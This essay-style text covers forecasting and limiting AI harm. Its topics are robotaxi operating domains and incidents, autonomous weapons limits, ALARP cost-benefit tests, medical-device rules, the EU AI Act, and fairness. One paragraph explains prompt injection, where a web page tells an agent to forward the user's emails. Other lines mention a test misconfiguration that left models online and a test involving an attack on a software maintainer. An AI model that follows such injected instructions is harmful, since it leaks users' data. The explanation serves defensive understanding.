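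People often don't know the rate of harm outside a system's intended conditions, because they have tested the system only within them. The formula still gives a range for the overall rate, since every probability lies between 0 and 1. If 1% of use falls outside those conditions, the overall rate could be anywhere from about one in 100,000 to about one in 100. If only one use in a million does, the overall rate must lie between 1.0 and 1.1 in 100,000. Keeping a system inside its intended conditions therefore makes the forecast much more precise, even if nobody learns anything new about the system.

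This calculation requires a clear boundary between inside and outside, and some way of finding out how often use crosses it.

### Operational design domains

Engineers call the conditions in which a self-driving car is designed to drive itself its operational design domain. These include the types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The standards organisation SAE International classifies a car as Level 4 if it can do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, and as Level 5 if it can do so under all conditions. No Level 5 car exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States. Every driverless car therefore has a domain that it is supposed to stay inside.

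In California, the domain is also a legal limit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a manufacturer to get a permit before deploying autonomous cars on public roads, and to apply again to change the operating conditions. A map from the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, shows the domain of the robotaxi company Waymo in northern California, including an expansion the DMV approved on 21 November 2025.

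A car can easily detect some of the boundaries of its domain. Satellite positioning shows whether it has left the approved area, and a clock shows whether it is night. Noticing that workers have closed a lane is harder, because the car has to interpret cones, signs and gestures, which it can misinterpret like anything else on the road. It may then leave its domain without detecting it.

The standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards in road vehicles that arise even when every component works as designed, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. When engineers know that a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the car until the risk is acceptable or exclude the scenario from the conditions in which the car is meant to operate. They use simulations and road tests to find hazardous scenarios that nobody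 has thought of, which they can then handle in the same way.

Statisticians can estimate how often a new hazardous scenario will appear, even though nobody can count the unknown ones directly. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method based on how many kinds of event have been seen exactly once. If a million trips have produced 20 kinds of trouble that occurred only once each, the next trip has roughly a 20 in a million chance of producing a new kind. The estimate assumes that the next trip comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so it would be too low for a company about to enter a new city.

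In the early years of robotaxis, most crashes seem to have come from scenarios that developers had not expected. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four kinds. In 50% of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the other two kinds, missed obstacles and bad plans, which caused the remaining 17%.

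In one of the unexpected cases, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit the pedestrian. It then moved to the kerb with the pedestrian underneath, dragging them about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a collision, but here it made the injuries worse.

The high share of rear-end crashes does not by itself show false braking, because a car that avoids most other crashes will have a high share of rear-end ones even if it brakes normally. In Waymo's published data up to June 2026, front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of its crashes with injuries, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. But Waymo had 88 of these collisions, while human drivers would have had about 169 over the same distance.

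### Robotaxis within their domain

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had about 58. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
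| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rates are low and similar across cities. The highest is 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 3.4 times for human drivers. Using the combined rate in the other four areas to forecast Atlanta's would have given 0.67. The observed rate was 0.81, which is close, especially since it comes from only about seven crashes. Waymo also found in an earlier update that its safety record held up after it added airport trips and unified its service area in the San Francisco Bay Area. So a forecast of how often the cars crash can stay accurate when the context changes moderately.

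An independent study by IIHS researchers also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers, but the difference was smaller. It estimated that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. In San Francisco the difference was only 35%, although Waymo's own injury data show a larger advantage there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The studies count different crashes over different years. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which can change the results substantially if those streets are unusually dangerous.

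These records apply to the places where the cars have driven. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Crash rates also don't measure some problems, such as blocked streets.

### When the context changes around the car

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

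The trouble came from too many cars needing help at once. Each car met only one dark traffic light at a time, which was a known scenario. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the fleet needs 100 people, even though no car is any worse at crossing a junction. Testing one car would not reveal this problem, however long the test ran.

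The size of the fleet is therefore part of the context. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars on the road, and found them effective in smaller power cuts. A post from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for remote staff who treat each car as independent. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of what hundreds of frozen robotaxis could do during an earthquake, flood or fire.

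Some changes in context can be foreseen. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. The holiday crowds were predictable. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes how the company tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet before a storm that November, then paused the service when streets flooded. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

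Construction zones on freeways have been harder to manage. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). In May 2026 it suspended them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve how its cars handle such zones (SFist, 2026). It did so because the cars could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to a recall notice that Neowin describes.

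Waymo later resumed its freeway rides, and the problem recurred. Three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It then withdrew from freeways in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

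The ban set a boundary that the cars could reliably detect, unlike the edge of a work zone. A car may misread a row of cones, but its map shows which roads are freeways. The ban also keeps the cars off the many miles of freeway where nobody is working.

Robotaxi companies at least find out quickly when their cars meet something new. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how expansion to 15 US cities keeps exposing the cars to situations they aren't prepared for. Most of these have ended in a blocked street or a recall. Armies can't count on getting such mild warnings when a weapon meets a new situation.

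### Limits on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so the people who activate it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to those where no civilians are present. It also called for human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

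Limits on area and duration reduce the number of things the weapon can encounter. Suppose a vehicle the weapon would mistake for a tank enters each square kilometre once every 100 hours on average. A weapon that watches one square kilometre for an hour has about a 1% chance of encountering such a vehicle. A weapon with the same recognition software that watches ten square kilometres for ten hours has about a 63% chance.

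Limiting the types of target also narrows what the weapon has to recognise. A ship's defensive gun that fires only at fast incoming missiles has an easier task than a drone searching a town for military trucks. But an attack on a permitted type of target can still be unlawful. For example, a weapon may correctly recognise a tank but fail to recognise that its crew is surrendering.

These calculations are less reliable when an enemy is trying to defeat the weapon. Soldiers can disguise a tank as a lorry, park it beside a school or build decoys to draw fire. Even when an army can decide where and for how long its weapon operates, the enemy controls much of what the weapon detects.

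Cummings argues that commercial self-driving cars still depend on remote staff, and that weapons move too fast for people to supervise them in the same way. Because many failures of self-driving cars emerged only on real roads, Cummings recommends that countries build physical test ranges rather than rely on simulation. Testers can use a range to learn how dust or glare affects a sensor, but they will learn less about an enemy's tricks, because they have to invent the tricks themselves.

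How predictable a system needs to be may depend on its use, so Holland Michel asks what level is appropriate for each. An error by an underwater weapon far from shipping lanes endangers fewer civilians than a similar error by a weapon used in a city.

States have not yet agreed on binding limits for lethal autonomous weapons, so each army largely decides for itself how tightly to restrict the context in which its weapons operate. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states at a United Nations conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument on these weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including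 the United States, Russia and Israel, weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

### Assistants and agents without a fixed domain

A robotaxi company can draw its domain on a map, but developers of general-purpose AI models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context, according to Habli, because they present the models as suitable for almost anything. They may forbid certain uses, such as making weapons, but this doesn't describe the conditions under which the model works well. Without such a description, nobody can say what share of use falls outside those conditions or fill in the formula for inside and outside harm.

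A chatbot's users supply most of its context. One person may ask it to shorten a poem, and the next may paste a blood test into the same text box and ask whether to stop taking a drug. A user can change the domain this much in one sentence, whereas a robotaxi company would need a new permit for such a large change.

With agents, strangers supply some of the context. When an agent opens a web page, the model's input includes the page's text along with the user's instructions. If the page contains an instruction to forward the user's emails to a certain address, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but anyone who can publish a web page can try new wordings.

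A firm that deploys a general-purpose model can restore some control by building a narrower system around it. Suppose a library wants an agent to answer questions about opening hours and renew loans. It can give the agent access to the catalogue but not the internet, let it renew a loan at most twice, and pass all other requests to a librarian. The library can then write realistic tests, because it knows roughly what its members ask. It also knows that the worst result of a mistaken renewal is a book coming back late.

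This doesn't remove technical unpredictability. Habli points out that firms using a general-purpose model often lack enough access to the model and its training data to judge how likely it is to cause harm. The library therefore has to measure the error rate itself and repeat the tests when the developer updates the model. It also can't limit the effects of what the agent says as firmly as it limits renewals. If a member asks about chest pains and the filter fails to pass the question to a librarian, a wrong answer could do far more harm than a failed renewal.

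### Costs and failures of restriction

Restrictions make a system less useful, and people sometimes respond in ways that undo the benefit. A hospital might allow its chatbot to answer only questions about 50 common drugs. A nurse with a question about another drug may then use a phone to ask a public chatbot that the hospital has neither tested nor restricted. The hospital's records would show excellent results because they would leave out the questions most likely to get wrong answers.

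Narrowing the domain can even increase the total harm. In the earlier example, 1% of use fell outside the domain and the total failure rate was 1.1 × 10^-4. Suppose the developers narrow the domain, which halves the failure rate inside it but also doubles the share of use that falls outside. The total failure rate then nearly doubles, to about 2 × 10^-4. The developers can avoid this by enforcing the boundary in software or by keeping the domain broad enough to cover what most people need.

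Attackers look for where enforcement is weakest. A filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in a rare language or in code. When developers fix one gap, attackers move on to others, so the share of use outside the domain can rise again even if ordinary users behave as before.

People can also be wrong about a context they believe they control. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. The testers had good reason to think that nothing the models did could affect outsiders, so they had little reason to watch for it. A false belief that a context is closed can be more dangerous than open use, where people know they have to take precautions. The testers could have checked for a connection simply by trying to open an outside website from inside the simulation before starting the test.

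## Weighing expected benefits against unforeseen harm

Limiting an AI system's inputs, tools and place of use makes it more predictable, but some risk remains after all the chosen safety measures are in place. Someone then has to decide whether the system's benefits justify this residual risk, even though nobody can list all the harm the system might do.

### Justifying both use and refusal

Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, propose a principle of "justified and overridable uses". It requires an organisation to justify declining AI as well as adopting it, because using too little AI loses potential benefits, and using too much, or using it for the wrong tasks, creates risks. The organisation must base its justification on an analysis of the ethical risks and benefits in the given context of deployment. It must also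 be able to reverse a decision to adopt or decline AI if the consequences are bad.

Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues wrote the principle for defence organisations, and only for uses that do not involve physical force, such as logistics and cyber operations. They left combat to later research. But little of their reasoning is specific to the military. Part of it comes from earlier work on AI for social good, in which researchers pointed out that AI is often not the most effective way to address a social problem.

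In support work, the analysis might compare faster decisions with the loss of human expertise. An army that lets AI test its software could end up with no staff who know how to test it, which would make it hard to stop using the AI. For an offensive cyber operation, the army must also respect international humanitarian law, including the principle of proportionality. This principle is difficult to apply when planners have to weigh damage to data or services against a military aim.

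People easily overlook the harm of refusing to use AI. Suppose an ambulance service expects a system that ranks emergency calls to save 12 lives a year through faster dispatch and to cause two deaths through wrong rankings. Refusing the system would then lead to ten more deaths a year than using it. Nobody could identify the patients it would have saved, whereas a patient who dies after a wrong ranking is known, and the death probably leads to an inquiry.

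The two deaths are only the harm that the service foresaw. The service can't estimate the unforeseen harm directly, but it can calculate that this harm would have to exceed ten deaths a year to change the decision. It can then ask whether a system that only ranks calls, and whose rankings staff can change, could plausibly cause that many deaths.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The principle of justified use does not specify how much risk is too much. British safety law has a more detailed test, called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses it in settings as different as fairgrounds and chemical plants.

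The first step is to place the risk in one of three bands. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001, gives approximate boundaries for risks of death:

| Band | One person's risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
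| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

HSE treats these figures as guidelines, and few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000, about one in 21,000 construction workers died at work. Under a separate criterion for major industrial sites, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

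If the risk is not in the unacceptable band, HSE compares the operator's precautions with established good practice, which settles most cases. If a new technology has no established good practice, the operator has to consider further precautions and compare the cost of each with the risk it would remove.

This comparison deliberately favours safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents, but under ALARP the operator would normally have to adopt it. In two extreme examples from HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending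 it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

No formula determines when costs become grossly disproportionate to benefits, but guidance for HSE inspectors gives rules of thumb. For risks to workers, costs may be up to 3 times the benefits before the operator can refuse a measure. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE considers it unlikely that this figure would be multiplied by a factor above 10, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

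That result depends heavily on the estimated frequency of explosions. If explosions were 30 times as likely, the company might have to spend £2.8 million. Engineers can often estimate such frequencies from the failure records of pumps and valves, but for a new AI system they may have little more than a series of tests without a failure.

### A measure whose value depends on an unknown rate

Consider an invented gas supplier whose AI system decides 10 million times a year whether a drop in pressure means a leak. In rare cases, a wrong decision leads to a death, which the supplier values at £2 million. (HSE's own figure was about £1 million in 2001.) An extra sensor check would cost £3 million a year and halve the rate of fatal errors. Whether the supplier has to add it depends on that rate:

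| Fatal errors per decision | Deaths per year without the check | Value of harm averted by the check | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 1 | £1 million | 3 |
| 3 × 10^-7 | 3 | £3 million | 1 |
| 3 × 10^-6 | 30 | £30 million | 0.1 |

Suppose the supplier's best estimate of the fatal error rate is 10^-7. The check then costs three times as much as the harm it averts, so with a disproportion factor of 2, the supplier could refuse it. But if the only direct evidence is a million representative tests without a fatal error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10^-6. At that rate, the check averts harm worth ten times its cost, and refusing it would be indefensible even in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

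The upper bound is pessimistic, and the supplier doesn't have to treat it as the true rate. It could give each rate a probability. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 10^-7 and a 10% chance that it is 3 × 10^-6, the average is 3.9 × 10^-7. The check would then avert £3.9 million of harm a year on average, more than it costs. A 7% chance of the higher rate would be enough for the check to pay for itself, and with a disproportion factor of 2, the check would be required at a chance of just under 2%.

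The supplier could also try to prove that the check is unnecessary. With a factor of 2, it would have to show that the rate is below 1.5 × 10^-7, which takes about 20 million clean tests. At 10 pence each, these would cost £2 million, or two-thirds of the check's annual cost. With a factor of 10, the supplier would need 100 million tests, costing £10 million. Adding a precaution may therefore be cheaper than proving that it isn't worth having.

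According to HSE's checklist, which deals with a smaller version of this problem, the inputs to such an analysis can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. A cost that exceeds the limit for gross disproportion by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure, unless the operator has already used the extreme value. In the gas example, the cost exceeds the limit by a factor of only 1.5, while the estimated rate could be too low by a factor of 30.

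The uncertainty also affects which band the risk falls in. HSE's bands refer to each person's risk per year, so the number of decisions about each person matters. If the 10 million decisions concern 10 million people, each person's yearly risk is between 1 in 10 million and 3 in a million. If they concern 100,000 people, with 100 decisions about each, the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000. The lower figure is tolerable, but the higher one is above the limit for the public, and would still be above it if the sensor check halved the risk. Even after a million clean tests, the supplier would then not know whether it may use the system at all.

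### Adapting ALARP to AI

In their 2022 report on the predictability problem in national security, Taddeo and colleagues recommend adapting ALARP into a risk assessment framework for AI, so that organisations deploying potentially unpredictable systems have practical guidance on managing the risk. ALARP suits this purpose because it does not require an operator to eliminate risk, a requirement that would rule out almost every AI system, and because it makes the operator responsible for showing that a further precaution is not worthwhile.

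The framework would apply to teams of people and machines rather than to AI systems alone. Software that is safe with an analyst who checks its suggestions can be dangerous with one who accepts them all. Taddeo and colleagues also call for standards and certification schemes that assess how predictable a system is, and for audits of the teams that use it. The more serious the decisions a system supports, the lower the acceptable risk should be. In the gas example, this could mean using a higher disproportion factor or assuming a failure rate closer to the upper bound.

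Taddeo and colleagues say that an ALARP framework would not be enough on its own to identify and mitigate the risks, and they call for further policy, guidance and training. One reason is that a cost-benefit comparison can only cover hazards that someone has identified. Before the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test in July 2026, nobody had listed an attack on a software project's maintainer as a hazard, so nobody could have calculated how much it was worth spending to prevent one.

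Relying on a list of known hazards also makes general precautions look less valuable than they are. Removing an agent's internet access prevents the harms that its developers have thought of and many that they haven't. If the developers count only the harms on their list, they may reject the restriction even when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They could correct for this by adding an allowance for unlisted harms, perhaps based on how often earlier systems produced surprises, but the allowance would be very rough.

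Some of the possible damage also has no obvious monetary value. Taddeo and colleagues want cost-benefit analyses in national security to include effects on human rights and democratic values. If an AI system wrongly places people under surveillance, an agency can count the cases, but any sum of money it assigns to them will be controversial.

ALARP also relies on good practice to settle most cases, and much of that practice has yet to be developed for AI. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, still bases its decisions on the tolerability of risk. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the ONR, examines how nuclear regulation could safely allow AI, including how to deal with its uncertainty, and identifies areas that still need research.

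### Rules for medical devices and high-risk AI

Makers of medical devices, including software, follow a related procedure in the international standard ISO 14971. They first set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They then identify hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate the risk of each. To reduce a risk, they try a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally information for users.

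If the manufacturer can't practicably reduce a risk enough to meet the criteria, it may compare the risk with the device's medical benefits and go ahead only if the benefits are greater. A machine that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 could pass this test if it treats a deadly disease, but not if it removes wrinkles. The manufacturer must also evaluate all the remaining risks together. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer collects information about its use and looks for hazards it had missed.

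Under ALARP, HSE's gross disproportion test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The benefit-risk analysis in ISO 14971 instead compares the remaining harm with the good the device does, which is closer to the principle of justified use. The standard has no counterpart to HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 because it leaves the criteria to the manufacturer.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The gas supplier's leak detector would probably be one of them. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must reduce these risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be "judged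 to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. Article 9 doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk or specify how to weigh a system's benefits.

Read literally, Article 9 would oblige the gas supplier to add the sensor check at any failure rate, whether it cost £3 million or £300 million, because the check is technically feasible. Other parts of the article support a milder reading. They limit it to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through development, design or information for users, and call for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures.

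This wording was disputed before the Act was adopted. The European Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser (2023) argued that this standard was unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's draft amendments, which relied on reasonableness and comparing costs and benefits. The final text limits the duty to what is technically feasible, but still has no test for when a measure becomes too expensive.

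Article 9 addresses unforeseen harm mainly through monitoring. A provider can't analyse a risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but it must evaluate new risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on the market. The article therefore gives little protection to the first people who suffer such a harm, although later users may benefit from what the provider learns.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review), they start on 2 August 2028. Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must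 comply by 2 August 2030.

So until August 2028, a company selling diagnostic AI in the EU has to satisfy medical device law but not Article 9. After that, it can combine the two sets of procedures. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the organisations that Taddeo and colleagues advise will need another framework.

### When the probabilities are guesses

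Critics of quantified risk assessment object that its probabilities are often guesses. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, warns that numbers can create false certainty about a technology that changes quickly and behaves differently from place to place. Budish also argues that the greatest risks of AI concern matters such as justice and fairness, which people define differently. On this view, AI governance should rely more on qualitative judgement and on discussion among the people affected, even though the results will be less predictable than those of a fixed numerical rule.

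HSE's own work shows that qualitative assessment can be effective. Pinner Fair brings about 50,000 people into the narrow streets of a London suburb every year. In 1993, HSE staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the fair, and ranked the crowd risks on a five-point scale from very low to very high. They did not need to know the probability of a crush to see that workers should not take down rides while crowds were still present. They discussed the results with the organisers, the local authority and the emergency services, who agreed on changes to the layout and organisation. A follow-up in 1994 found significant improvements.

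However, observers at a fair can see most of the hazards. If they watched the gas supplier's system for a day, they would probably see no fatal errors, whether the rate was 10^-7 or thirty times higher. A calculation is useful there even if its inputs are guesses, because it shows which guesses matter. To decide about the sensor check, the supplier only needs to know whether the failure rate is above or below 1.5 × 10^-7. If it can't tell, it has a reason to add the check.

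The monetary value of a death is uncertain too, and HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* recommends testing how much the result depends on such values. If the supplier used £4 million instead of £2 million, the harm averted by the check would be worth twice as much at every failure rate. This doubling matters less than the thirtyfold uncertainty about the failure rate, so further argument about the value of a death would do little to settle this decision.

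When even the range of probabilities is unclear, HSE recommends building credible scenarios, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. It may assume, for example, that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. The more uncertain the risk, and the more irreversible the harm, the stricter the precautions should be. HSE also doesn't conclude that there is no risk just because there is no evidence of one, although a thorough search that keeps finding nothing is some evidence of safety.

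Guesses are more dangerous when the person making them benefits from the result. A supplier that wants to avoid a £3 million expense can choose a low failure rate, a low value for a death and a low disproportion factor, each of which might look reasonable on its own. An outside reviewer can counter this by redoing the calculation with each input at the high end of its plausible range. The method fails when the worst outcome is a catastrophe so large that the answer depends on its tiny, unknowable probability.

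### Who bears the risk and who gains

A cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that a large benefit to some people does not by itself justify endangering others. Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Without exceptions, this right would forbid nearly everything, including driving. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of accepting risk, Hansson therefore allows exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

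Driving can meet this condition because most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from a system that lets people drive. Robotaxis might meet it even for pedestrians who never ride in them, if they hit fewer pedestrians than the human drivers they replace. The condition is harder to meet if a company tests an unreliable system in one neighbourhood and then sells the improved version in another. The total benefit could be large, but residents of the first neighbourhood would have taken the risk for the benefit of residents of the second.

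ALARP partly answers this, because HSE's upper limits protect each individual and no total benefit normally justifies exceeding them. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers. But below these limits, the risk can fall mostly on a few people. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas use in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million per year, within the broadly acceptable band. Some landlords skipped safety checks to save money, which put their tenants at higher risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average.

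An AI system's average error rate can hide the same kind of inequality. Suppose the gas supplier's system makes one decision a year about each of 10 million people, with an average fatal error rate of 10^-7, but all of the fatal errors happen in the 1% of homes with old pipes. People in those homes face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the average. Testing also reveals less about their risk, because a million representative tests would include only about 10,000 from such homes. That is enough to rule out rates above 3 in 10,000, but not to show that their risk is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000.

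The supplier could run extra tests in these homes, apply the limits to each group separately, or install the sensor check only where the pipes are old. If the check costs the same for every home, covering only this 1% of homes would cost £30,000 a year and still avert the full £1 million of harm, since all the fatal errors occur there. The fairer policy would then also be the more efficient one. But if the people at highest risk live in remote homes that are expensive to reach, the supplier would have to choose between protecting them and preventing more deaths elsewhere for the same money.

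What counts as a fair distribution is partly a political question. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that governments have not agreed on risk tolerances for AI, and argue that setting them requires democratic deliberation. HSE's figure for industrial disasters has a history of such deliberation. It comes from studies of the risk to people living near the chemical and oil installations on Canvey Island. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers judged it to be just tolerable after improvements.

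Public consultation can also produce a stricter rule than the risk figures alone would justify. In 1993, four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The historical risk of death in such activities was low, but the public wanted operators to be licensed, and the government introduced licensing in 1996. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that people expect from organisations in charge of the young. People may reasonably expect more from some uses of AI for similar reasons, such as a system that a school chooses and its pupils can't refuse.

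Consultation also has drawbacks. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2025) write that organisations turning ethical principles into guidance face trade-offs, including over how wide a range of people to involve. In defence, wide consultation may conflict with secrecy, and the people most at risk may live in another country.

### Comparing AI with people

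Human decision-makers are unpredictable too. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. An organisation may be keeping the less predictable option if it rejects AI for making inconsistent decisions but has never measured how consistent its employees are.

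Applying the principle of justified use means comparing the results of using an AI system with what would happen without it. Without an AI diagnostic system, a patient in a city hospital may see an experienced specialist, while a patient in a remote village may see no doctor at all. The same system could therefore be justified in the village and unjustified in the city, even if it made the same mistakes in both.

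The average person is often the wrong baseline. Average crash rates for human drivers include crashes by people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi slightly safer than average could be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The right comparison also depends on whether the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, taken a taxi with a professional driver, or driven home from a bar.

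Two decision-makers can also have similar error rates but harm different people. Suppose doctors miss 200 dangerous tumours among 10,000 patients, while an AI system misses 100, including 20 that the doctors also miss. If the hospital replaces the doctors with the system, 180 patients gain and 80 lose. The net benefit is large, but Hansson's question about fairness applies to the 80, especially if they have something in common, such as a rare type of tissue. If the hospital uses both and investigates every alarm from either, it misses only 20 tumours. However, it would have to investigate more false alarms, and the doctors might become less careful knowing that the system was also checking.

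A single AI model's errors can be more concentrated than those of many people. If 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance per year of picking up a bad habit that harms ten patients, then on average about ten doctors a year harm 100 patients between them. If all 1,000 doctors instead rely on one model, which has a 1% chance per year of acquiring a flaw that harms ten patients per doctor, the average is still 100 patients a year, but the flaw harms 10,000 patients in about one year out of 100 and none in the others.

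HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people, which reflects the view that it matters in itself whether deaths are concentrated in one accident. Such an accident could overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in medicine. But a flaw that harms thousands of people in the same way may be easier to notice than ten unrelated bad habits, and the developer can correct it everywhere with one update. The size of the disaster therefore depends partly on how quickly someone detects the flaw.

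People's mistakes are also easier to guard against because they are familiar. Hospitals know that doctors make more errors when they are tired, so they limit working hours and arrange second opinions. They can't prepare in the same way for an AI system's unfamiliar errors, so more of these may go unnoticed even if the system makes fewer errors than a doctor. A fair comparison would count the errors that reach patients after the usual checks, not just the errors that doctors and AI systems make.

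The baseline can also change after an organisation adopts AI. If the gas supplier dismisses the engineers who used to interpret pressure readings, its only alternative to the AI system five years later will be people without their experience. The system will compare more favourably with human judgement than it did at the start, even if it hasn't improved. A supplier that wants to be able to reverse its decision has to keep training and employing some engineers, and it should include their wages in the cost of the system from the beginning.

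## Trials, staged release and withdrawal

A randomised trial can fairly compare an AI system with the people it would assist or replace, even when nobody can predict the system's answer in a single case. Researchers randomly assign people to the system or the usual service, so that the two groups are alike on average, and then compare the results.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

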